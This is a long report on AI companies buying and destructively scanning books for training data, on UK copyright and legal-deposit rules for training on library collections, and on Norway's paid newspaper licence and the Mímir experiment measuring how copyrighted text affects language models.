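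*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes an email to Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, from someone at a company named 2077AI. The sender wanted prices for 3,001 titles and shipping to China. Most were academic books published in 2020 and 2021 by houses such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press. De Vries and several colleagues who received the email thought it was spam. It did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions. Zoom Books, a Canadian firm that some German and Swiss reports linked to similar orders, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that its purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading business.

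The most alarming claim was that AI companies were pulping the last surviving copies of old books. In August, *なぜAnthropicなどAI企業は、古書を買い集め裁断し処分しているのか* (Roeloffs, 2026), Forbes Japan's translation of a Forbes article, reported that the claim had drawn writers, archivists and historians into a furious online campaign. Maiberg complained in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that his July article had gone viral mainly through a post that misrepresented it and caused confusion.

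None of these reports identifies a book whose last copy was destroyed. Dealers such as Allan Stypeck in Washington and Derek Walker in Edinburgh describe this as a possibility. In a passage that FlowingData reproduces, one bookseller told Maiberg that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs, and suspected that buyers were working through a list of ISBNs. Anthropic says that none of its programmes buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books.

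Scanning could still destroy the last copy of a book, though no such loss is proven, because a book can have an ISBN and still be scarce. Brown sold the scanners a 1981 catalogue of theses on Austronesian languages, which no dealer would call antiquarian and which may survive in only a few dozen copies. A South African dealer he quotes sent them Afrikaans poetry and obscure local histories. The ISBN rule is also not strict. Brian Lake, a London dealer, told the Camden New Journal's *Second hand bookdealers report boom in titles ‘nobody wanted' to feed A.I* that his one AI-related order was for an old printed catalogue of his own shop's stock. The loss of a last copy would be most likely among small-press books from the past fifty years.

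### Cutting compared with cradle scanning

An anonymous Amazon worker described the Las Vegas process to Maiberg (2026), in *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Staff unpack the books into plastic bins and send them to a station where colleagues scan the barcodes to remove duplicates and unwanted titles. The rejects go into cardboard boxes six or seven feet tall. Managers said the rejects went back to the sellers, but the worker doubted it. Other staff slice the spines off the remaining books and feed the pages through scanners. Loose pages from different books drop into the same boxes, so nobody could reassemble a volume.

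In cradle scanning, the book rests open in a V-shaped support while cameras photograph the two facing pages. An operator, or sometimes a machine, turns the leaves, and the book goes back on the shelf afterwards. Google digitised library books without destroying them, and libraries generally do the same with their own collections. Cradle scanning is slower than scanning loose sheets, and text near the inner margin can come out curved or hidden if the binding is tight. Loose sheets lie flat and usually give a cleaner image.

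A company with two million 300-page books has 600 million pages to scan. The Law Society of Ireland gives the speed of the scanners in Anthropic's project as 80 to 120 pages a minute, and the table below uses the middle of that range, 100 pages a minute, for cut books. For the cradle, it uses 20 pages a minute, assuming that an operator turns a leaf every six seconds. It also assumes two minutes to cut each book, one person at each machine, wages of $20 an hour and 16-hour days for 180 days.

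| | Cutting and sheet feeding | Cradle scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 pages a minute | 20 pages a minute |
| Scanning time | 100,000 hours | 500,000 hours |
| Machines needed | 35 | 174 |
| Wages, including cutting | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| Wages per page | 0.6 cents | 1.7 cents |

On these assumptions, saving the books costs about $6.7 million more, or $3.35 a book. Brown guesses that Anthropic could have avoided the destruction for "a few extra million", which is about right for wages alone. The full price of careful scanning is higher. At the estimated $16 a book for Google's programme, two million books would cost $32 million, or just over five cents a page. The $16 estimate presumably also includes transport, equipment and software.

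An extra $3.35 a book matters more when the books are cheap. Brown's four sales to buyers he took to be AI companies came to $439, an average of about $110. The increase is trivial at that price, but it nearly doubles the cost of a $4 paperback from a mega-dealer. Time probably matters more than cost. A company that wants its data in six months would need five times as many machines, and it would then have two million intact books to store, sell or give away.

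### What disappears with the paper

A scan preserves a book's words and, if it is good, the look of its pages, including any notes in the margins. Anthropic's contractors scanned the covers of softcover books but not hardbacks, so the hardback bindings went unrecorded. Once a book is discarded, nobody can examine its paper, stitching or ink. Historians use bookplates, inscriptions and library stamps to work out who owned and read a book. Scans may show these marks if they are on a page, but the company has little reason to index them.

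The scans also belong to a private company. Alsup allowed them partly because Anthropic kept them to itself, so it could not open its library to readers without weakening its legal defence. The public cannot read the text unless another copy exists. If the company fails or loses interest, it has no duty to keep the files.

Little is lost when most copies of most modern books are destroyed. Mike Floreani, who sells books online from Texas, told the Journal that the stock he sent to bulk buyers had sat unsold for years and was in no sense a collection of cultural artefacts. One of Brown's colleagues said that 80% of the books they sold to bulk buyers had been on sale for 15 or 20 years and would almost certainly have ended up in a dumpster or a donation box. A London dealer told the Camden New Journal that scanning was better than landfill. Booksellers have also needed the money. *The AI Book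 Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a bookseller who kept two assistants and stayed in business because of the orders.

The argument is weaker for books that somebody would have bought. Another of Brown's four was a first edition from a Dr. Seuss series. At $150 it was the cheapest copy on a large marketplace, so the next collector has to pay more. Brown refused to ship a Ray Bradbury book inscribed to a late customer he had known, and found another dealer to send an unsigned copy. Most sellers he surveyed seem to be making similar choices, holding back books worth more as objects than as text, but they can do this only for books they recognise as special.

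### How much deposit copies protect

Legal deposit protects against this kind of loss better than the public argument might suggest. Buyers prefer books with ISBNs, which deposit libraries also find most easily. The pamphlets and privately printed histories that deposit tends to miss are the least likely to appear on a buyer's list of ISBNs. If a scanning company destroys a British novel from 1985, the British Library should have a copy, and several of the other five deposit libraries probably do too.

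Recent academic books are more vulnerable to destructive scanning because some of the largest academic publishers now deposit only files. The titles on 2077AI's list are of this type. If bulk buyers destroyed the paper copies, deposit libraries would still have the text but no printed copy of many titles. Few of these books are in danger today because universities bought many copies, but university libraries have no legal duty to keep them.

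The deposit of foreign books depends on other countries' laws. The worker in Las Vegas saw German and Russian books, pallets of new Japanese books, and many books from the University of London. Japan and Germany have deposit laws, but many countries cannot enforce theirs.

Deposit also protects only one version of a book, so it cannot replace a copy that a scholar annotated for thirty years. A book that survives only in a reading room is harder to use than one a student can buy for £6, even if historians would count it as safe.

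### Limits on the practice

The limits that companies and dealers have described are voluntary. Anthropic says it avoids rare books, Musk told his staff to spare them, and some booksellers cancel the orders, which can damage their ratings on the marketplaces. "Rare" has no agreed definition, and nobody outside the companies can check whether they spare rare books. The US federal statute that protects some artworks from destruction excludes books.

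Amazon's staff already scan each barcode to see whether the company needs the book. The same step could easily check how many libraries hold it, and set aside any title with fewer than, say, five library copies for cradle scanning or donation. This check would not work for books without a barcode, or for the many older ones whose only record is a card or a poor catalogue entry. The British Library's cataloguing backlog since the 2023 cyber-attack would also make some recent books look scarcer than they are, though that error would only lead a company to save a common book.

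### Would a shared library scan stop the cutting?

Each company that builds its own book collection destroys a copy of every title. If ten companies want the same 1990s engineering manual, ten copies are pulped to produce ten nearly identical files. A library could scan its copy once, without damaging it, and supply the file to all ten. Tarkowski and colleagues explored a shared collection of this kind for universities and small firms in 2024.

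The obvious objection is that the richest companies would also gain. They have already taken millions of books without paying, and a public library would now save them the cost of buying and scanning more. Authors would lose the small benefit of second-hand sales, which pay them nothing but keep some bookshops open. A library could partly address this by charging companies and passing money to rights holders, but it would then need a licence and a way to find out who holds the rights to out-of-print books. Dealers like Floreani would add that the plan solves a problem that barely exists, since nobody wanted most of the pulped books.

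A shared collection of scans would also need to include the books that companies are buying. These are mostly titles with ISBNs, published from about 1970 onwards, and almost all are still in copyright. The books that an American library can share freely were published before 1931. Releasing those might be worthwhile for other reasons, but a company buying from a list of ISBNs would still order from second-hand shops. To change that, libraries would need legal permission to scan and supply books from the past half-century.

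## The United Kingdom: may deposited books be used to train AI?

A British deposit library can give an AI company a scan of an out-of-copyright novel. If the novel is still in copyright, the library needs the rights holder's permission. If the book arrived by electronic deposit, the library may not give the file to a developer at all. The government spent 2025 considering whether to loosen copyright for AI training, and in March 2026 it postponed the decision.

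### What copyright law lets a library copy

The UK's text and data mining exception is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, in force since 2014. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy acknowledges the source where practicable. A contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable.

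A company training a commercial chatbot does not meet the research condition. A university cannot make the copies for it either, because a copy infringes copyright once someone transfers it to another person, or uses it for another purpose, without the owner's permission. The University of Sheffield's guide *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* explains that researchers can normally publish their code and findings, such as word frequencies, but never the texts themselves.

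The natural reading of the section seems to be that one person can make the copy and another can analyse it, provided both have lawful access. On this reading, a library could scan a book for a visiting historian and let her analyse the file on the library's computers, but could not let her take the file home. Some researchers complain, however, that "lawful access" is ambiguous.

It is also unclear how much AI training the exception covers. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, which thinks the exception permits some training but not "the whole lifecycle of AI models and systems". RELX, a journal publisher, wants official guidance that a developer must license the works before commercialising a model trained under the exception. For example, a university could train a model for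 research and sell it two years later, and a novelist whose book was in the corpus would have to show either that the research had been commercial all along or that the model contained the book. The High Court's Getty ruling in 2025 made the second argument harder, but Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

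A separate exception, in section 42 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, allows a librarian to copy an item in the permanent collection to preserve or replace it. It covers items consulted only on the premises, held in closed collections or lent only to other libraries, so nearly all deposited books qualify. The library must also find that buying another copy is not reasonably practicable. The exception is more generous than the British rule Larivière described in 2000, but it still rules out scanning a novel that any bookshop can supply.

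A library may show its scans to readers on dedicated terminals in its building, and may supply a reader with a "reasonable proportion" of a book for non-commercial research or private study. It may send a whole book to another library that is not run for profit if it cannot reasonably trace anyone who could authorise the copy. No copyright exception lets it send whole books still in copyright to a company.

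### The extra restrictions on electronic deposit

Under section 7 of the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003*, libraries and their readers may not use, copy or pass on electronic deposits unless regulations permit it. Anyone who suffers loss from a breach can sue.

These restrictions are separate from copyright, so the mining exception does not remove them. Section 29A makes certain copying non-infringing and overrides contract terms, but it does not override other statutes. A reader at a library terminal has lawful access to a deposited e-book in the ordinary sense, but still may not copy it for analysis.

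*The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* set out the permitted uses. Readers must wait at least seven days after delivery before they can view an online publication. A copyright owner can ask a library to withhold a title for up to three years, and can renew the request. The library must have reasonable grounds to think that viewing would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Libraries may copy and convert the files for preservation, must always keep at least one version, and may transfer files to one another.

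Regulation 20 is the most important provision for AI. It lets a deposit library use the material for its "own non-commercial research". Staff at the National Library of Wales could presumably run software over deposited e-books to study how Welsh spelling has changed. They might also train a small language model, but it is unclear whether the wording permits this. Regulation 20 allows use, and the 2003 Act treats copying as a separate activity, except for temporary copies needed for the use. Saving a cleaned and tokenised corpus to disk looks more like copying than use.

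Releasing the finished model could also be a problem. The Act's restrictions apply to any copy of a deposited file "at any remove". In the song lyrics case, the Munich court found that a model's weights contained the lyrics. If the weights of a model trained on deposited books contained passages from them, publishing the model could amount to transferring deposit material to the public.

### An 1870 novel

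Copyright in a British novel expires 70 years after the end of the year in which its author died. A novel published in 1870 would still be in copyright only if its author had lived until at least 1956, so it is in the public domain. The restrictions on electronic deposit do not apply either, because the novel was deposited in print, and a library's scan of a printed book is not a deposited electronic work.

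The library may scan the novel, train on it, publish it online, or give or sell the file to any developer in any country, including for commercial use. This requires no change in the law. Oxford has already agreed to supply digitised material to OpenAI. The library needs money and staff to fetch and scan the books. At the $16 a book estimated for Google's programme, scanning 100,000 Victorian volumes would cost about $1.6 million.

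The library has to check which edition it is scanning. A 1985 paperback of a Victorian novel may contain an introduction and notes that are still in copyright, so staff would do better to scan a Victorian printing.

### A 1985 novel by a living author

If the author dies in 2045, copyright in this novel lasts until the end of 2115. The deposit library owns a printed copy and may lend it to readers in its reading rooms. It may scan the novel for preservation only if it cannot reasonably buy another copy. It can buy one while the book is in print. Once the book is out of print, whether it can may depend on the second-hand market, and a £4 copy online would suggest that the library should buy that instead of scanning. The bulk buying of 2025 and 2026 could therefore make preservation scanning easier to justify by removing cheap copies from the market.

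A university researcher with a reader's ticket could copy the novel for non-commercial analysis, but copying books at scale would be slow. At 20 pages a minute, the speed assumed earlier for cradle scanning, one person would need 2,500 hours to photograph 10,000 novels of 300 pages each, which is more than a year of full-time work. The resulting corpus would be large enough to adapt an existing large language model but far too small to build one.

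A commercial developer cannot use the library's copy of this novel for training without permission. Sending an employee with a reader's ticket would not help, because the purpose would still be commercial. Training in the United States, where fair use might protect it, would not help either. The copyright law that applies depends on where the copying happens, and the library would be scanning the book in Yorkshire. A company can, however, buy a used copy from a British dealer, ship it to Nevada and scan it there.

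The author or current rights holder could license the scan. A contract signed in 1985 will not mention AI training, so the library might have to ask both the author and the publisher. Alternatively, Parliament could pass an exception for commercial training and allow libraries to supply scans under it, or a collective licence could cover out-of-print books whose rights holders nobody can find.

### A 2024 e-book

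A novel that arrived as a file in 2024 is the easiest of the three to train a model on, since it needs no scanning and little cleaning, but it is also the one the library has the least freedom to share. The British Library may preserve the file, show it to one reader at a time, use it for its own non-commercial research and send it to the other five deposit libraries, such as the Bodleian at Oxford. None of these libraries could pass it to an AI company such as OpenAI. A visiting researcher can have a digital extract instead of a printout only if the copyright owner agrees.

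Even with the publisher's full consent, a library could not give a deposited file to an AI developer. The regulations let a library transfer deposited files only to other deposit libraries and, for legal publications, to the Faculty of Advocates, with no exception for publisher consent. A publisher that had agreed could hardly sue for its loss, but the library would still be breaking the rule. In practice, the publisher would send its own file directly to the developer.

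Section 7 also sets no end date for the restrictions. When copyright in the 2024 e-book expires, anyone who owns an ordinary copy can train on it, but on the wording of the Act the deposited file will remain restricted. The same problem already affects classics. If a publisher issues the 1870 novel as an e-book and deposits the file, the library may give a developer a scan of the Victorian printing but not the much cleaner e-book text.

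Ministers could change this without a new Act, because section 7 lets them permit any of the restricted activities by regulation, and under the 1988 Act anything those regulations permit does not infringe copyright. The developer would still need its own permission for the copies it made afterwards. The change would also face political hurdles. The minister who made the 2013 regulations consulted publishers, declared that the rules did not unreasonably prejudice their interests, and obtained the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A minister would find it hard to make the same declaration about giving new e-books to companies that could otherwise pay for them.

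### The consultation and the government's retreat

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI with four options. The government could leave the law as it was, strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in all cases, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it unless the rights holder had opted out in machine-readable form. It preferred the last option, which resembled EU law.

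The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Of these, 81% wanted stronger copyright, 10% wanted no change, and only 3% backed the government's proposal of an exception with an opt-out. Even fewer wanted the exception without an opt-out. Many responses followed templates that campaign groups had circulated, so the percentages partly reflect how well the creative industries organised. But opposition to the opt-out was broad, and some large AI developers also disliked it because they expected rights holders to opt out so many works that the exception would be of little use.

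Neither exception would have helped a deposit library much. The UK government explained that data mining exceptions cover copying but do not let a supplier communicate the works to the public. A library might have been able to scan the 1985 novel for mining, but it would have needed a further right to distribute the scan to developers. Both exceptions also required lawful access, and a company in California does not have lawful access to a book in a closed stack at Boston Spa unless the library grants it. All four options concerned copyright, so the restrictions on deposited e-books would have stayed in place.

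The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* required the government to report on AI and copyright. Twelve days before that report appeared, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee urged ministers to rule out an opt-out exception for commercial mining and to put licensing first. It also wanted developers to disclose their training data in more detail than the EU requires. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, adds in *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) that the committee blamed the threat to creators on widespread unlicensed use and poor transparency rather than outdated law.

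In its report of 18 March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred approach and declined to pursue the unrestricted exception. Ministers said they would not reform copyright until they were confident a change would meet their objectives, and proposed to gather evidence and watch court cases abroad. They also chose not to intervene in the licensing market or extend UK copyright law to models trained overseas.

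The report did leave open the possibility of an exception limited to science and research, or to uses in the public interest such as detecting harmful content online. It might cover some commercial research, such as a drug company analysing journal articles it already subscribes to. The exception would not cover training general-purpose models, and the government suggested it could also exclude models whose output competes with the works they were trained on. Under such a rule, a small firm might work with a library to analyse novels from 1985 for a research project, but OpenAI could not use those novels to improve ChatGPT.

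Progress since then has been slow. The government had replied to the peers by 22 May, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). On 27 August it answered Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, by pointing to a review of how creators can control their work. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, asked a minister who was now responsible for AI and copyright. In the same letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when that review would appear and when a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, due that summer, would begin. With ministerial responsibility still unclear, the government was unlikely to change the law on deposited books soon.

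### The Creative Content Exchange

The government has been building a marketplace instead of introducing a new exception. In June 2025 it announced the Creative Content Exchange, a place to buy, sell and license digitised cultural material. On 26 January 2026 the government's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* named 12 institutions for the pilot, including the National Library of Scotland, Oxford University's libraries and museums, and the National Archives. The list did not include the British Library, although Lisa Nandy, as culture secretary, had named it alongside the National Archives and the BBC as "sitting on what we think is a gold-mine" for AI companies. According to Pinsent Masons, the law firm that reported her remark, she blamed the institutions' reluctance to share on a lack of trust and incentives.

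The same press release announced five projects on public data. In one, the National Archives will explore how to make its legal data ready for AI, so that businesses such as cafés and shops can get cheap help with matters such as employment contracts. The National Archives publishes the UK's legislation, and the Crown owns the copyright in it, so the state can open up much of this data on its own authority. It cannot do that with a deposited novel whose copyright belongs to someone else. A related scheme, the National Data Library, has over £100 million in funding, according to the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026). It is a programme for public sector data and, despite its name, has no connection with legal deposit.

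The exchange was due to have a working pilot platform by summer 2026. A team based at the Natural History Museum was still developing the technology on 23 July, when UKRI, the government's research funding body, updated its page *Creative Content Exchange*. UKRI wants the marketplace to support itself by 2030 and to offer standard licensing terms that make owners confident about dealing with AI companies.

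The exchange changes who negotiates over deposited books, but not what may be sold. The National Library of Scotland could offer scans of the 1870 novel immediately and the 1985 novel only if the rights holder joined in, but it could not offer the deposited e-book. The exchange would be more useful if it brought together authors who hold rights in out-of-print novels and libraries that hold the only convenient copies, since neither can sell a usable file without the other.

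### Should the law be changed?

The objection on principle is about consent. Publishers deposit books because the law compels them to, and few of the authors can have imagined a language model. UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Supporters of an opt-out reply that authors who object can withdraw. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators and others, called that burdensome for individuals and impossible for large numbers of works. This objection is strongest for works on the web, where copies turn up on sites the author does not control. A deposit library has one catalogue, so it could publish a list of titles, wait a year and leave out any book whose author or heirs objected. But it would still scan the books of authors who never saw the list, so the scheme would give notice without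 really obtaining consent.

Payment is a harder question because a market for AI licences already exists. The Independent Publishers Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. The Publishers Association, which also represents larger publishers, cited a finding that developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licences, and argued that better enforcement would raise the figure. Supplying the same books free from the deposit libraries would undercut these sales. The Society of Authors complained that even the government's list of options was harming the market by creating uncertainty.

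These arguments are much weaker for books that are out of print. An author whose 1985 novel is out of print earns nothing when a company buys a used copy and scans it, so a small fee through a library would be an improvement, though the Creators' Rights Alliance itself expects payments to individuals to be very small. A copyright centre at Bournemouth University instead proposed a levy on AI systems, so that developers would not have to negotiate for each work. The government doubted that all sides would agree on a fair rate.

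The most practical objection is that publishers might stop trusting the libraries. When ministers introduced electronic deposit, publishers and libraries jointly described it as an archive that "does not prejudice publishers’ commercial interests" (Joint Committee on Legal Deposit, *Joint communication from JCLD members*, 2013). About half of new books now arrive as files on that understanding. Print is still the default, so publishers who thought their files were going to AI companies could refuse new agreements and go back to sending printed copies. They would pay for printing and postage, and the libraries would lose searchable copies and need more shelving. Small presses might stop depositing, since they would risk little by doing so.

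The libraries could avoid most of that risk by leaving electronic deposits out of any AI scheme and starting with printed books that have been out of print for, say, 20 years. Publishers might still fear that the scheme would gradually extend to newer books. An Act of Parliament would reassure them more than a promise from the libraries, whose policy on keeping paper already has an exception.

Supporters of wider access argue that the public paid to keep these collections and should get more use out of them. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for research access, objected to the opt-out because people would have to license again material they could already lawfully read. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wants section 29A to cover a broader range of research, including partnerships between public bodies and companies. GLAM-E Lab, which advises museums and libraries on open access,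 told the government that institutions could digitise their vast out-of-copyright holdings for mining without any reform.

Technology companies care more about training at scale. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an exception without an opt-out, while Google preferred a modified opt-out plus a separate exception for research. TechUK, the industry's trade body, said its smaller members had trouble getting data in bulk. The Startup Coalition argued that developers would train on British work regardless, so a strict law would only deprive Britain of the economic benefit. That argument is persuasive for text on the open web, which a company can copy from anywhere, but much less so for the deposit collections. A book that nobody has digitised stays out of reach until a library decides to scan it, which gives the UK unusual bargaining power over that material.

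It is less clear that the British public would benefit if anyone could train AI on deposited books. Large firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. These firms would gain at least as much from free access as a British start-up would. The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) reported that five creators' organisations, including the Society of Authors and the actors' union Equity, already describe what AI companies have done as "industrial-scale theft". Charging the largest companies and giving universities and small firms cheap access would answer part of this criticism.

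The work would also need funding. Scanning one million books at $16 each would cost $16 million. If staff spent 15 minutes looking for each title's rights holder, at £20 an hour, the search would add £5 million, before any fees. The British Library expects a deficit this year, so it could not absorb these costs. A developer might fund the scanning, but it would probably want a period of exclusive use in return, which would defeat the purpose of making one scan for everybody. Public funding would avoid that condition, but ministers would have to justify paying to supply some of the richest companies in the world.

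## Norway: a paid licence to train on the national library's newspapers

Norway pays its newspapers NOK 45 million a year, roughly $4.5 million, to let the National Library of Norway train language models on their articles. The library signed the agreement on 19 December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses the copying of Norwegian books and newspapers and distributes the fees. The library gives the finished models away but does not release the newspaper text.

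### Why Norway could move first

Norway's national library already had the text in digital form. Norwegian publishers must deposit what they print, and according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), the library has digitised nearly every Norwegian-language book and about 85% of all newspapers published in Norway. A British library that wanted to do the same would first have to retrieve and photograph the volumes.

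Holding the files did not give the library the right to train on them, just as it would not in Britain. But the library could negotiate with a single organisation, Kopinor, which had already licensed books to it. Under that older licence, people in Norway can read in-copyright books on the library's website, though they generally cannot download or print them. Some newspapers had also let the library use their text for language technology. According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024), those agreements tended to put more weight on the words and how they fit together than on the content of the articles.

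The government asked the library for a model that would be the best in the world at Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, and at Sámi, the indigenous languages of the far north. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to pursue that goal.

### The Mímir experiment

In November 2023 Norwegian rights holders' organisations asked the government for compensation for the use of their works in AI training. To get evidence for a compensation scheme, the culture ministry asked the National Library to measure how much protected works improve a language model. In January 2024 the library formed a consortium with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology for the project, named Mímir. The final report was due on 1 July, so the researchers had six months to collect the data, train the models, write the tests and interpret the results. Rights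 holders consented to the use of their works, and the team also relied on research provisions in the copyright act.

Most of the protected text came from the deposit collection. Where the OCR was poor or paywalled articles had never reached the library, the team got files from the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted.

The researchers built two corpora. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, program code, government reports, out-of-copyright books and some newspapers. The extended corpus had 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from protected books and 9.1 billion from protected newspapers.

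The base corpus was not entirely free of copyrighted text. It included web pages, most of which are in copyright, and newspapers from the language technology agreements. The Norwegian version of the report, the National Library of Norway's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), describes it only as mainly free of protected content. The extended corpus added the publishers' books and newspapers, but about 15 billion of its extra 42 billion words were mostly foreign-language text and code, which the team added to keep the languages in the same proportions. Part of any difference in results between the two corpora could therefore come from these other additions.

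The team trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters (weights) each, using 270,000 hours of AI chip time. These were small models even in 2024, 25 times smaller than GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each corpus, and another on each corpus starting from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mainly on English. All four were trained on the same amount of text, about three passes over the base corpus or two over the extended one. The team then trained a further version of each on nearly 5,000 written instructions with model answers, to teach it to do what users ask. The other nine models each started from the model trained from scratch on the base corpus and continued training on one slice of the protected works, such as newspapers or fiction.

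The researchers used 28 test tasks, grouped into nine skills: judging whether a review is positive or negative, fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, Norwegian grammar and idiom, summarising, translation, and the variety and readability of the model's own prose. They scored each skill out of 100 and added the scores, for a maximum total of 900.

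| Starting point | Base corpus | Extended corpus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From scratch, then instructions | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B, then instructions | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

The protected works helped a model trained from scratch, and the gains were mostly in Norwegian grammar, summarising and judging reviews. Those gains nearly disappeared when training started from Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral had already learned from so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar books and articles. They did not test whether the 0.6% difference was statistically significant.

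This matters because hardly anyone would now build a Norwegian model from scratch. Mistral 7B scored 448.0 before the team gave it any Norwegian training, more than the from-scratch model trained on the whole extended corpus. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to the culture minister, states that Mímir established that newspapers and books improve language models. That claim fits the top row of the table but exaggerates the results in the bottom two.

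### Why fiction seemed to make the model worse

The next table gives a rough idea of which kinds of text helped. Each score is for the from-scratch base model after further training on one of the nine slices.

| Extra training text | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 436.8 | +5.5% |
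| All books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books written in Norwegian | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Non-fiction | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |

As training data, newspapers did twice as well as books with half as many words, but their advantage came mainly from two of the nine skills tested. The newspaper model gained 20 points in Norwegian grammar and idiom and 11 points in translation. One of the grammar and idiom tests is about commas, which edited newspaper prose probably teaches very well. On the other seven skills together, the newspaper model did slightly worse than the base model.

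The fiction model produced the most varied and readable prose of all 17 models but scored lowest of the nine slices on grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for novels that run for pages without a full stop. The fiction model still beat the base model at grammar, but its total was lower because it lost four to six points each in truthfulness, reading comprehension, summarising and translation. De la Rosa and colleagues write that fiction was the only slice to lower the total, but their detailed scores also put translated books below the base model. The two slices presumably share many novels.

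This result does not justify paying novelists less. The team trained one model per slice, so a difference of 1.4% could be due to chance. Because the fiction slice is small, the model went through it about five times, compared with about two for newspapers, and this repetition may have caused some of the harm. The tests were also poor at detecting what a model might learn from fiction. The library acknowledges in its report that Norwegian had no proper test of creative writing and that the suite may favour commercially valuable, routine tasks.

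All nine models also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, about 16% extra, and the team did not train a comparison model for the same number of steps on more of the base corpus. Some of the gain credited to newspapers or non-fiction may therefore come from longer training. The models processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,200 words, so Mímir could not test the usual argument for training on books, which is that they are long.

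The researchers knew most of this. Their report says a better method would have been to remove each slice from the extended corpus in turn and train a new model from scratch each time, and that comparing the two approaches would have taken about five times the computing power.

The team had meant to publish the experiment's base corpus and the models trained on it, because every source had agreed to redistribution. Newspapers had let the library use their text for grammar and vocabulary under older language technology agreements. Once rights holders saw from the results that the text was worth money, some demanded a new interpretation of those agreements, and the library could not release the models. It removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and trained replacement models, which did about as well.

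### What the library and Kopinor agreed

The *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, the English version of Kopinor's contract, lists 23 organisations on whose behalf Kopinor signed, including the Norwegian Authors' Union and the association of comedy writers. Most of them gained nothing directly, because the agreement covers only newspapers. It excludes books, magazines, weeklies and the trade press, as well as photographs and illustrations in newspapers.

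The library may not use the newest articles, but the contract is badly worded on this point. The English version covers press publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which could mean that the library may use an article only during its first year. The Norwegian original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller*, is just as ambiguous ("opp til ett år fra publiseringstidspunktet"). But Kopinor describes the permitted content on its website as more than one year old, and the National Library of Norway says on its licence page that the year is counted back from the model's publication. A model released in September 2026 could therefore be trained on newspapers published up to September 2025.

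In practice the library has been more cautious. Pernille Børset, head of legal affairs at the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which negotiated for the newspapers, told the trade paper Journalisten that for now training can only use content up to the end of 2024 (Greger, 2026, *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*). The newest articles are worth the most to the newspapers, so the delay protects what they mainly sell.

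The library may train general language models on the text, but not specialised models that could deliver news services. It may publish the general models free of charge, under a licence attached to the agreement. Norwegian universities that train research models on the newspapers can publish the models on the same terms, provided the library has a legal right to share the corpus with them.

The library may not pass the corpus to anyone else without the rights holders' agreement. If a company buys permission from the newspapers, the library will help deliver the text, subject to a further agreement. The company would get clean, digitised text, and the newspapers would not have to retrieve their own back issues. The British libraries have no such role for in-copyright works.

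Either party can end the agreement by giving notice by 30 September, but not before 2027, so it runs at least until the end of that year. The fee rises with consumer prices. Ending the agreement does not affect models that the library has already trained and published. That is sensible, since nobody could recall the files people have downloaded, but it means that the newspapers cannot withdraw their articles from those models.

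### Extended collective licensing

Kopinor represents a large share of Norwegian writers and publishers, but not everyone whose work is in the newspapers. For example, a woman who wrote a column from 1978 to 1985 for a local paper that closed long ago may never have joined a union and may still own the copyright in her articles. Under an ordinary licence, the library would have to find her or leave out her articles, and searching for thousands of people like her would cost more than their articles are worth.

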